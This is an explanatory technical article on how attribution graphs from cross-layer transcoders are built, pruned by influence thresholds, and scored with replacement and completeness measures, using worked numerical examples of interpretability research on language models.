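# Pruning attribution graphs, and the replacement and completeness scores

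## Attribution graphs and why they needed pruning, 2024 to early 2025

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model computes its next token on a single prompt. Its nodes are the pieces of the prompt, the internal features active on it and the candidate outputs, and each edge shows how strongly one node raises or lowers another. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe the inner workings of neural networks in terms people can follow. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the graphs in their present form in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Raw graphs are much too large to read, so the paper also provided a pruning procedure and two scores for how much of a graph runs through interpretable features rather than unexplained error.

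### The parts of a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector (the embedding) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every token position keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector without erasing what was there. Writing $x$ for the residual stream at one position, a layer does two things in turn:

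$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} \text{attention}, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a set of weights, called the attention pattern, that determines how much the current position takes from itself and from each earlier one. It then multiplies the vectors at those positions by a fixed matrix and adds up the weighted results. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately, passing its vector through a wide row of simple nonlinear units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable next token.

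Each part of the model only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any point is the sum of contributions from all earlier parts. Attribution graphs depend on this because a sum can be split among its terms.

### Features and transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues used features rather than neurons as nodes because a single neuron often responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. Like others in the field, they trained a second, much wider network to stand in for part of the model, with a penalty that keeps most of its units at zero on any given input. These units are the features, and many of them correspond to something a person can name, such as Polish surnames or the end of a plural subject.

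The older kind of feature network, the sparse autoencoder, takes a vector from inside the model and rebuilds the same vector out of a few features. That describes what the vector contains but leaves the MLP's own computation as opaque as before. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and reproduces its output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave it this form:

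$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $z$ lists the feature activations, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. On models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders achieved at least as good a tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity as sparse autoencoders. In a blind comparison of 50 random features from each, raters found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that changing the target makes features harder to interpret.

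These are per-layer transcoders: one for each MLP, with features that contribute to that layer's output alone. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features take their input at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is then a sum over all features up to that layer:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

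Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) produce smaller graphs than per-layer transcoders. Models often strengthen the same piece of information at layer after layer, and per-layer transcoders have a separate feature for each repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" the per-layer graph had a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, and the CLT reduced them all to features in layer 1. The smaller graph can mislead, though, because the original model may actually use several steps that the CLT graph no longer shows.

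### The local replacement model

Replacing a model's MLP layers with transcoder features gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had 10 million features, and its replacement model had the same top next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These were moderately hard prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. That rate is impressive for so drastic a substitution, but too low to rely on the replacement model to explain what the original did on a given prompt. Small reconstruction errors at early layers also grow as later layers build on them.

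Ameisen and colleagues therefore built a corrected copy for each prompt, the local replacement model. They ran the original model on the prompt and recorded its attention patterns, MLP outputs and normalization denominators. (Before each attention or MLP part, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size, and the denominator is that measure.) They then replaced the MLPs with the CLT and held the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values. At every layer and token position, they added back the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction, as a constant.

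On that one prompt, the copy's activations and logits exactly match the original's. The copy is constructed to match, so this is no evidence that the two models work the same way. The paper compares the copy to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it farther away. Only experiments can measure mechanistic faithfulness, the paper's term for how closely the copy's responses to perturbations match the original's.

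Freezing makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. In the original model, doubling an early feature's activation would shift the attention patterns, which come from comparing residual vectors, and change the normalization denominators. The change would also pass through the nonlinear neurons of every MLP in between. In the local replacement model, the attention patterns are constants, so each attention head is a fixed matrix, and normalization is multiplication by a fixed number. The MLPs are gone, and a route through a third feature counts as two edges instead of one. Only additions and fixed multiplications remain between the source and the target, so doubling the source's activation exactly doubles its direct contribution to the target. The only remaining nonlinearity is the activation function at each feature.

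A graph built this way shows what information moves from one position to another, but it cannot show why attention moved it.

### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph lays out the local replacement model as four types of node.

| Node | Stands for | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | one token of the prompt | no | yes |
| Feature | one active feature at one token position | yes | yes |
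| Error | the part of one MLP output that the transcoder failed to reproduce | no | yes |
| Output | the logit of one candidate next token | yes | no |

The graph includes output nodes for the most probable tokens, adding them until they account for 95% of the probability or reach a maximum of ten. Fewer than three were usually enough. Error nodes affect everything downstream, but the graph doesn't show where they come from, and they have no readable meaning.

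The weight of the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times a virtual weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The virtual weight $w_{s \to t}$ is calculated by carrying the decoder vector of $s$ along every linear route to the layer and position of $t$ (straight up the residual stream or across positions through the frozen attention heads), then taking the dot product of the result with the encoder vector of $t$. A CLT feature has a decoder vector for each layer it contributes to, so the virtual weight sums the results for all of those layers below the target's layer. The weight is called "virtual" because the original model doesn't store it anywhere. Embedding and error nodes have no activation to multiply by, so their own vectors replace the scaled decoder vector.

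The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, the value it has before its activation function applies. That value, $h_t$, is the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the residual stream at its layer and position. In the local replacement model that residual stream is a sum of what the embeddings, earlier features and error nodes put there, each carried forward by a fixed linear map. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

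$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

Suppose a feature has three incoming edges of 4, 1.5 and −2. Its pre-activation is their sum, 3.5. The CLT's activation function leaves any value above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero, so if 3.5 is above the threshold, it is also the activation. An outgoing edge with a virtual weight of 0.5 then has an edge weight of 3.5 × 0.5 = 1.75. Once the nonlinearities are frozen, a single backward pass from a target gives the exact direct effect of every earlier node on it, as Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *circuit-tracer*, their paper on an open-source implementation.

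### The acronym graph

Ameisen and colleagues introduce their graphs with an example about an invented organisation. They gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG", which its tokenizer treats as a single token.

The simplified graph has three main paths, starting at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features active on each word feed into features at the final position that promote the word's first letter in its proper place in the acronym. Those feed into features for longer pieces, such as "say DA_" and "say DAG", which raise the DAG logit. The word features also have direct edges to the logit, which represent information that attention carries over without an intermediate feature. Other features that are active inside an acronym, or on an N at the start of one, also raise the DAG logit.

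"National" has almost no influence in the graph. The authors guess that the word matters mainly by shaping attention patterns, an effect the frozen model leaves out.

Turning the raw graph into this picture took a good deal of manual work. For instance, three features are active on "Digital", each for the word in different cases and contexts. Here it matters only that the word begins with D, so the three were merged into one "supernode". The result was then tested on the original model by flipping the sign of a group's activations while holding attention patterns fixed. Flipping either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" group disturbed the "say DA_" features, as the graph predicts.

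### Too many edges

About a hundred CLT features are active at each token position, so a ten-token prompt gives around a thousand feature nodes. An edge can run only from an earlier layer to a later one, and never backwards in the text. If the features are spread evenly over the layers, this rules out roughly three quarters of the million ordered pairs and leaves some 250,000 edges. The number grows with the square of the prompt's length. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, averaged 235 active features per token, so by the same arithmetic a twenty-token prompt yields over five million edges. Ameisen and colleagues also put the count in the millions, even for short prompts. Most of these edges are negligible, but it is hard to tell which ones.

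Two papers from 2024 already contained answers. Dunefsky and colleagues used an algorithm that searches for paths, starting from one target feature. It computes the attribution of everything that could feed the target directly: features in lower layers, attention heads and the token embedding. It keeps the $N$ highest, extends each one step further back in every possible way, keeps the $N$ best of the longer paths, and repeats this for a set number of rounds. A second algorithm merges the surviving paths into a graph without counting any contribution twice. The attributions are similar to the edge weights above. For two features at the same position, the direct attribution is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The method already treated attention scores as fixed and normalization as a constant.

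The search could be effective. In one trial on GPT2-small, the researchers picked a feature at random and traced its paths without looking at any of the text that activated it. The paths led back to features for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening parenthesis. From these, the researchers guessed that the feature marked semicolons inside academic citations. When they then checked the text, it contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

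But a greedy search chooses each step using only the information available at that step, so a node that affects the target through many weak routes can be dropped in favor of one with a single strong route, even if the first node's total effect is larger. The algorithm also ranks attributions by signed value, so it drops inhibitory contributions first. The graphs had no nodes for transcoder error, though the paper notes that one could add them, following a method published a few months earlier.

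That method came from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, who worked with sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They split each internal vector into a sum of features plus an error term, and treated both as nodes. To rank the nodes they used the indirect effect, the change in some measure $m$ of the output when one node takes the value it would have on a different prompt:

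$$\text{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

If the clean prompt is "The teacher" and the other prompt is "The teachers", $m$ might be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". Running the model again for each node would be slow, so they estimated the effects from gradients. They kept the nodes whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold in absolute value, then did the same for edges with a second threshold.

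Unlike the path search, this method scored a node by its effect on the final output. But a circuit small enough to read could still explain the behaviour poorly. For verb agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like…"), a node threshold of 0.1 left 86 nodes, few enough to label by hand, but their faithfulness was 0.21. This means that when everything outside the circuit was held at its average value, the model kept about a fifth of its performance above the baseline, in which every node was averaged out. Lower thresholds gave higher faithfulness. Across four agreement tasks, fewer than 100 nodes typically explained most of the performance, while circuits made of neurons needed around 1,500 to explain half.

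Deleting the error nodes in the residual stream badly disrupted the model, so a circuit drawn without them would have hidden much of what produced the answer. Marks and colleagues also noticed that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect when the autoencoders were better, and suggested using this share to measure autoencoder quality. The replacement and completeness scores of 2025 apply a similar idea to transcoder graphs.

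Ameisen and colleagues say their method is closest to the transcoder graphs of Dunefsky and colleagues, and that the core logic of building the graph is essentially the same. Their changes include cross-layer features, a better visual interface, error nodes, and "a more global pruning algorithm". The algorithm is more global because it ranks each node by its total influence on the output along all paths, so a node can be kept for the combined effect of many weak paths.

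## The pruning procedure of March 2025

Ameisen and colleagues prune a graph in two passes. They rank the nodes by total influence on the output and discard the weakest, then do the same with the edges between the remaining nodes. Both passes work on the finished graph, so they require matrix arithmetic but no further runs of the language model.

### From edge weights to influence

Raw edge weights differ in sign and size, and a very active feature has larger incoming weights than a barely active one. To put them on a common scale, the procedure takes the absolute value of each weight and divides it by the total for all edges into the same target:

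$$A_{t,s} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s' \to t}|}$$

The result is a matrix $A$ with a row for every target and a column for every source. Each row sums to 1, except the rows for embedding and error nodes, which are all zeros because those nodes have no inputs.

A small invented graph makes the steps easier to follow. It has one output L, two features F1 and F2, one token embedding E and one error node X. These are its normalized weights:

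| Target | from F2 | from F1 | from E | from X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| F2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| F1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The matrix $A$ holds only direct effects. F1 also reaches L by way of F2, and the strength of that path is the product of its edges, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. To find the strength of all two-edge paths from $s$ to $t$, one adds up such products over every possible middle node, which is exactly how one multiplies $A$ by itself:

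$$(A^2)_{t,s} = \sum_m A_{t,m}\,A_{m,s}$$

By the same argument, which *SCAN* (2026), a paper on editing the knowledge in language models, sets out step by step, $A^3$ contains the three-edge paths. The influence matrix $B$ adds up paths of every length:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The closed form is the matrix version of the geometric series formula. The series converges because edges only run forward through the layers, so every path is finite. The blog post *One Nonlinearity Left* confirms this on a toy eight-layer graph with 306 active nodes, where $A^8$ is already zero.

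A node's influence is its average entry in the rows of $B$ that belong to output nodes, weighted by each output's probability $p_t$:

$$\text{inf}(s) = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{outputs}} p_t\, B_{t,s}$$

In the small graph L is the only output, so take its probability as 1. Adding up the paths from each node gives:

- F2: 0.6
- F1: 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6
- E: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6
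- X: 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4

E has no edge to L at all, yet it has the same influence as F2, which has the strongest one.

A node's influence is also the probability that a random walk backwards from the output passes through it. At each step, the walk follows an edge with probability equal to the edge's normalized weight. Here the walk passes through F1 60% of the time and ends at X 40% of the time.

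The paper's pseudocode has an error in one line. It indexes $A$ with targets as rows, as above, but computes influence as $B$ times the vector of output probabilities. That product measures how much the outputs influence each node, which is zero everywhere because outputs have no outgoing edges. The probabilities have to multiply $B$ from the left. The paper's prose correctly describes an average over the output rows.

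### Removing nodes

The node pass sorts the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for 80% of the total. In the small graph, the influences add up to 2.2. F2, F1 and E together have 1.8, or 82%, so the pass keeps them and removes X. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) also keeps the smallest set of top nodes that reaches 80%. The 2025 pseudocode stops just before the total reaches 80%, so it would also remove one of the three tied nodes. The difference is negligible in a graph with thousands of nodes.

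The total equals the average number of steps in the backward walk, and it is more than 1 because a path counts once for every node it passes through. So keeping 80% of the influence isn't the same as keeping 80% of what drives the output, and Ameisen and colleagues say one can interpret the thresholds as percentages only "very roughly speaking".

Output nodes have to be exempt from pruning because $B$ gives them an influence of zero, so a literal ranking would delete what the graph is meant to explain. The circuit-tracer library always keeps output and embedding nodes and applies the cutoff to features and error nodes. *DifFRACT* (2026), which uses the same two passes on a diffusion model (a type of network mostly used to generate images), exempts error nodes as well. If error nodes can be pruned, the ones that remain understate how much of the computation the transcoder missed.

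### Removing edges

The edge pass starts from the pruned graph, normalizes each node's inputs again over the surviving sources only, and builds a new influence matrix. In the small graph, removing X raises the influence of E from 0.6 to 1, because every remaining path starts at E. The recomputed numbers therefore make a pruned graph look as if nothing were missing. To correct for this, Ameisen and colleagues count discarded nodes as error when they score a pruned graph.

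Each edge then gets a score, its normalized weight times the influence of its target:

$$\text{score}(s \to t) = A_{t,s} \cdot \text{inf}(t)$$

For an output node, the procedure uses the output's probability in place of its influence. An edge's score is the chance that the backward walk takes that edge. The procedure again sorts the edges and, by default, keeps the top ones up to 98% of the total score.

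To see this on all eight edges of the small graph, suppose that the node pass had kept X:

| Edge | Normalized weight | Influence of target | Score | Running share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2 → L | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 27% |
| E → F1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 49% |
| F1 → L | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 63% |
| F1 → F2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 76% |
| X → F2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 85% |
| E → F2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 90% |
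| X → F1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 95% |
| X → L | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 100% |

An edge threshold of 0.8 keeps the first five edges, since four reach only 76%. The default of 0.98 would keep all eight. The edges F1 → L and X → F2 have the same normalized weight, 0.3, but F1 → L ranks higher because L matters more than F2.

Cutting edges can leave a node with no path to the output, so *SCAN* adds a final step that removes any node that has lost all its outgoing edges.

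### How much pruning removes

At the default thresholds, pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges, though the exact ratios depend on prompt length. Most of the reduction in edges comes from the node pass. If a tenth of the nodes survive, only about a hundredth of the possible pairs remain, and the edge pass then has to remove roughly four-fifths of the remaining edges. Even so, a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and thousands or tens of thousands of edges, which is why the acronym graph still needed so much manual grouping.

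Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for another acronym prompt at four different node thresholds. They report the completeness of each result, which is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph still accounts for:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The first nodes pruned contribute little to completeness. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes but reduces completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. These figures don't show a natural stopping point at 0.8. The authors call their choice of thresholds arbitrary and set them by hand, weighing the loss of important paths against the need for a graph that a person can read.

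Other researchers have mostly adopted the same numbers. Hanna and Ameisen used 80% and 98% for the Qwen-3 family of open models, and *DifFRACT* did so for its diffusion model. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) instead keeps features up to 95% of cumulative influence by default. That typically reduces 600 to 5,000 features to between 200 and 700, which is too many to label comfortably by hand, but the method can handle them because it groups features into supernodes automatically.

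### Long prompts

Building the full graph takes one backward pass through the model for every active feature. This is slow on long prompts, and most of the work goes into nodes that pruning then discards. For such prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes build the graph adaptively. They first compute the incoming edges of the output nodes. They then use the partial graph to estimate which features have the most influence, compute the incoming edges of the top $k$, and repeat these two steps until they have explored a set number of nodes. They treat unexplored features as errors, with outgoing edges but no known inputs.

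The estimates can only be too low, because they omit paths through features that haven't been explored yet. A feature that acts mainly through many weak intermediates might therefore never reach the top of the queue. The greedy path search of Dunefsky and colleagues has a similar problem, but it is milder here because the ranking adds up all the known paths instead of judging each one alone.

The matrix of edges can also take up too much memory, so the library of Hanna and colleagues limits the number of feature nodes. The default limit is 7,500, according to *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, a package page on PyPI, Python's public software index. With the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder, a prompt of about 32 tokens would reach that limit.

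### Testing influence against ablation

Influence is calculated from the graph, so it may not predict what happens in the original model. To test whether it does, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features (switched them off) one at a time in the original model on 20 prompts.

In one test they measured how far each ablation shifted the model's probabilities for the next token, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. They then correlated the size of the shift with three possible predictors, all on logarithmic scales. Influence, which counts indirect paths as well as direct ones, predicted the shift best, followed by the weight of the feature's direct edge to the output and then the feature's activation.

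The other test used pairs of features. The researchers ablated the earlier feature, recorded the relative change in the later one's activation, and compared that change with the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of raw values, was 0.72. Relatively few pairs had high influence and no effect, or the reverse.

That figure is less impressive than it looks because of how Ameisen and colleagues did the ablations. A cross-layer feature contributes to many layers, and its contribution to a later layer may already be a consequence of its contribution to an earlier one. Changing all of these contributions during a normal run could therefore count the same effect twice. To avoid this, they used constrained patching, which computes the altered MLP outputs once for a chosen range of layers and holds them fixed while the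 model runs. The fixed values overwrite knock-on effects inside the range.

With attention patterns frozen too, the direct effect of one feature on another in the real model is almost the same calculation as the edge in the graph. The authors acknowledge that such experiments are almost certain to confirm direct edges, and guaranteed to when the patched range ends at the target's own layer. They are a real test only of indirect claims, such as that suppressing feature A will weaken C because A drives B and B drives C. The 0.72 pools direct and indirect effects, so it probably overstates how well influence predicts the indirect ones. The test on output probabilities is better evidence, since it compares influence with the direct edge weight under the same conditions, and influence still does better.

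### What pruning can lose

Both tests switch off one feature at a time, and the ranking scores each node separately, so neither the tests nor the ranking accounts for the combined effect of many weak nodes. Suppose an output receives 0.3 of its input from each of two features and 0.004 from each of a hundred others, and none of these features has inputs of its own. A threshold of 0.8 keeps the two large features and fifty of the small ones. It drops the other fifty, which are as influential as the fifty it kept and together supply a fifth of the output's input.

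Real graphs have something of this shape. Ameisen and colleagues describe features that receive many small inputs from many others, and concepts spread across several features. They took twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say during" feature was active on only some, and the features were more specialized in larger transcoders. Splitting a concept this way divides its influence among the features. Pruning happens before researchers group features into supernodes, so it can discard features that would have survived as a group.

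Inactive features are missing from the graph before pruning starts, which matters when the model's behavior depends on a feature staying inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing what kept the "can't answer" features off, but by default the graph omits them. The researchers found these features by pairing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and examining every feature that was active in at least one prompt of a pair. Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph by hand, but they must first guess that it matters.

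Taking absolute values in the first step also removes the distinction between raising a node and lowering it. A feature with incoming edges of 4, 1.5 and −2 ends up with normalized weights of 0.53, 0.2 and 0.27, so the inhibiting source gets more weight than the weaker of the two exciting ones. This is reasonable for deciding what to keep, because inhibition is part of the mechanism. The paper mentions setting negative weights to zero instead, which would ignore inhibition. With absolute values, however, high influence doesn't show that a node supports the output. If a feature excites a target along one path and inhibits it equally along another, the two effects cancel in the local replacement model, but both paths add to the feature's influence.

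The surviving edges do show their signs in the finished graph. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", basketball features have positive edges to the basketball logit and negative edges to the football logit. To explain why one token beat another, it can help to trace the difference between their logits, which circuit-tracer, now maintained by Decode Research, has supported since February 2026. In that graph, a direct edge that raises both logits equally has a weight of zero, so pruning discards it.

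## The replacement and completeness scores of March 2025

Error nodes have influence like any other node, so the influence values used to rank nodes for pruning can also measure how much of a graph is unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues used these values to define two scores between 0 and 1. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output traces all the way back to the prompt. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the graph's important nodes comes from nodes other than error nodes.

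### The replacement score

Researchers usually word the replacement score as a share of paths. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which applies both scores to graphs of conversations, defines it as the fraction of paths from embedding nodes to output nodes that run entirely through features. Taken literally, this would always be 1, because error nodes have no incoming edges and no path from an embedding can pass through one. The comparison has to be between paths that start at embeddings and paths that start at error nodes:

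$$R = \frac{\sum_{e \,\in\, \text{embeddings}} \text{inf}(e)}{\sum_{e \,\in\, \text{embeddings}} \text{inf}(e) + \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{errors}} \text{inf}(x)}$$

The random walk backwards from the output continues until it reaches a node without inputs, which is either a token embedding or an error node. The replacement score is the chance that it ends at a token embedding. In the small example graph, the token embedding E has an influence of 0.6 and the error node X has 0.4, so the replacement score is 0.60. Ameisen and colleagues confirm this reading in a note on path lengths, where they equate the score with the total influence of the embeddings in the unpruned graph.

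A walk that reaches an error node adds nothing to the replacement score, even if it first passes through three well-understood features. An edge that runs straight from a token to the output counts in full, though it involves no features.

### The completeness score

The completeness score looks at each node's direct inputs. For every node that has inputs, it takes the share that doesn't come from error nodes, then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence:

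$$C = \frac{\sum_t w_t \left(1 - \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{errors}} A_{t,x}\right)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

The weight $w_t$ is the node's influence if it is a feature and its probability if it is an output. In the small graph:

| Target | Weight | Share of inputs not from errors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| F2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| F1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Total | 2.2 | | 1.80 |

The completeness score is 1.80/2.2 = 0.82. It is higher than the replacement score because it gives what Ameisen and colleagues call "partial credit". A feature with 80% of its inputs explained adds to the score even if the paths behind those inputs soon reach error nodes.

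To score a pruned graph, one counts the discarded nodes as errors. Removing X then changes neither score, since X was an error node already. Removing a feature can be costly, and the two scores can disagree about which feature matters more. F1 and F2 have the same influence, but the results of pruning them differ:

| Graph | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing pruned | 0.60 | 0.82 |
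| F1 pruned | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| F2 pruned | 0.24 | 0.42 |

Without F1, the only path from E to L goes through F2 and has a strength of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Replacement falls by four-fifths and completeness by less than half. Ameisen and colleagues say their pruning reduces the number of nodes tenfold while lowering completeness by only 20%. The 20% figure applies to completeness, and the example shows that replacement can fall much further.

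The same rule can score a handful of hand-picked features. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their simplified diagrams this way because they had left out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as "this is a math problem" features in a graph about addition. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, does score such selections. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30 for a hand-labeled selection of 21 features. A low replacement score in such a case may reflect what the person left out rather than a failure of the transcoder.

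### How the two scores are related

The definitions imply a simple relation between the scores. What follows is a derivation from them, not a formula that Ameisen and colleagues state.

Let $T$ be the average number of steps in the backward walk. Each step leaves a node that has inputs, and the weight $w_t$ is the average number of times the walk leaves node $t$. The weights therefore add up to $T$, provided that the output probabilities are first rescaled to sum to 1. Completeness is then the share of all steps that don't lead into an error node. A walk can enter an error node only once, because it ends there, and the chance that it does so is $1 - R$. So out of $T$ steps, an average of $1 - R$ lead into errors:

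$$C = 1 - \frac{1 - R}{T}$$

For the small graph this gives 1 − 0.4/2.2 = 0.82, as before. The average has to include walks that end at error nodes, which are often shorter. In the small graph they take 1.9 steps on average, compared with 2.4 for walks that end at the token and 2.2 for all walks.

$1 - C$ is the error rate per step, and $1 - R$ is the error rate over a whole walk. Every walk has at least one step, so completeness can't be lower than replacement. For a given replacement score, completeness rises with the length of the walks. If the small graph's walks were twice as long and still ended at the token 60% of the time, completeness would be 0.91 instead of 0.82, though no more of the output would trace back to the prompt. Comparing the completeness of two graphs can be misleading if one has much longer walks.

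The relation depends on which nodes the average includes. Embedding and error nodes have no inputs, and therefore no input from errors, so a program that averages over every node counts them as fully explained. Their combined influence is 1, so including them changes the denominator from $T$ to $T + 1$ and raises the small graph's completeness to 0.88. Two programs can therefore give different scores for the same graph. Ameisen and colleagues' published figures fit the average that excludes these nodes. If the average included them, the paper's example of a cross-layer graph would have an average path of about 0.95 steps, which is impossible. Rounding could bring that up to just over 1, but then almost every path would have to be a single edge.

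### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders compared

That example is one of a pair of graphs that Ameisen and colleagues made for the same prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". One graph uses a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and the other uses per-layer transcoders, with 10 million features in each case. The last two columns below follow from the relation above:

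| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement | Error rate per step | Average steps, all walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 20% | 1.95 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 22% | 2.86 |

The two graphs have nearly the same completeness score, but their replacement scores differ by 0.24. At each step, the walk reaches an error almost equally often in both graphs, but it takes about one more step in the per-layer graph. If the per-layer graph kept its own error rate but had the other graph's shorter paths, its replacement score would be 1 − 0.22 × 1.95 = 0.57. Path length therefore accounts for most of the gap, and better reconstruction for only a little of it.

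For a broader comparison, the researchers used 260 short passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, with the books removed. The sample is small because graphs take a lot of computation to generate. The researchers chose moderately hard tokens at random, as in the next-token test of the replacement model. For example, a passage from a patent describes types of projector "depending on how images are", and the next word is "projected".

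Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores most, when averaged over unpruned graphs of these prompts. Adding features also helped a lot, but with diminishing returns. The transcoders for this model had between 300,000 and 10 million features.

A CLT takes more compute to train than per-layer transcoders with the same number of features because it has extra decoder vectors. For an 18-layer model, it has roughly nine times as many decoder parameters. When Ameisen and colleagues matched the two types by training compute, CLTs did better on some measures and about equally well on others.

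### Shorter paths and skipped steps

To measure path length directly, Ameisen and colleagues add up the strengths of all paths of at most $\ell$ edges from embeddings to outputs, then divide the sum by the replacement score. In the small graph, paths of up to two edges have a total strength of 0.36, or 60% of the 0.6 that reaches the output from E. The remaining 40% comes from the single three-edge path. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path had 2.3 edges in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. These averages leave out paths from error nodes, so they aren't directly comparable with the step counts in the table above.

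Much of the difference comes from the repeated strengthening of the same information across layers, which a CLT reduces to a single feature. In many language models, including this one, the residual stream grows from layer to layer. Normalization then shrinks everything in it, so a piece of information fades unless later layers keep strengthening it. In a per-layer graph, each round of strengthening adds a step where the path can break. At an error rate of 22% per step, only about 18% of walks would get through seven steps.

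This is an advantage if the rounds only repeat each other. But in the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, a group of Copenhagen features activates a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features take turns strengthening each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the CLT misrepresents it.

A transcoder can therefore get a higher replacement score by skipping steps that the original model takes. The score depends on whether a path reaches the prompt, and the formula doesn't compare that path with the model's own sequence of steps. This makes the cross-layer transcoder's large lead in replacement score hard to interpret, because part of it comes from removing needless repetition and part may come from leaving out computation.

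### Uninterpretable nodes and unexplained attention

Neither score measures whether a person can understand the features. The neurons of an MLP reproduce its output exactly, so a graph with every neuron as a node would have no error nodes and would score 1 on both measures, but it would be nearly impossible to interpret.

Ameisen and colleagues avoided this problem in their neuron baseline by setting weakly active neurons to zero and counting the loss as error. They chose the cutoff so that the remaining neurons were about as interpretable, by automated ratings, as the features of their smallest transcoders. CLTs and per-layer transcoders both did substantially better than this baseline. The scores are informative in such a comparison because a separate measure controls for interpretability.

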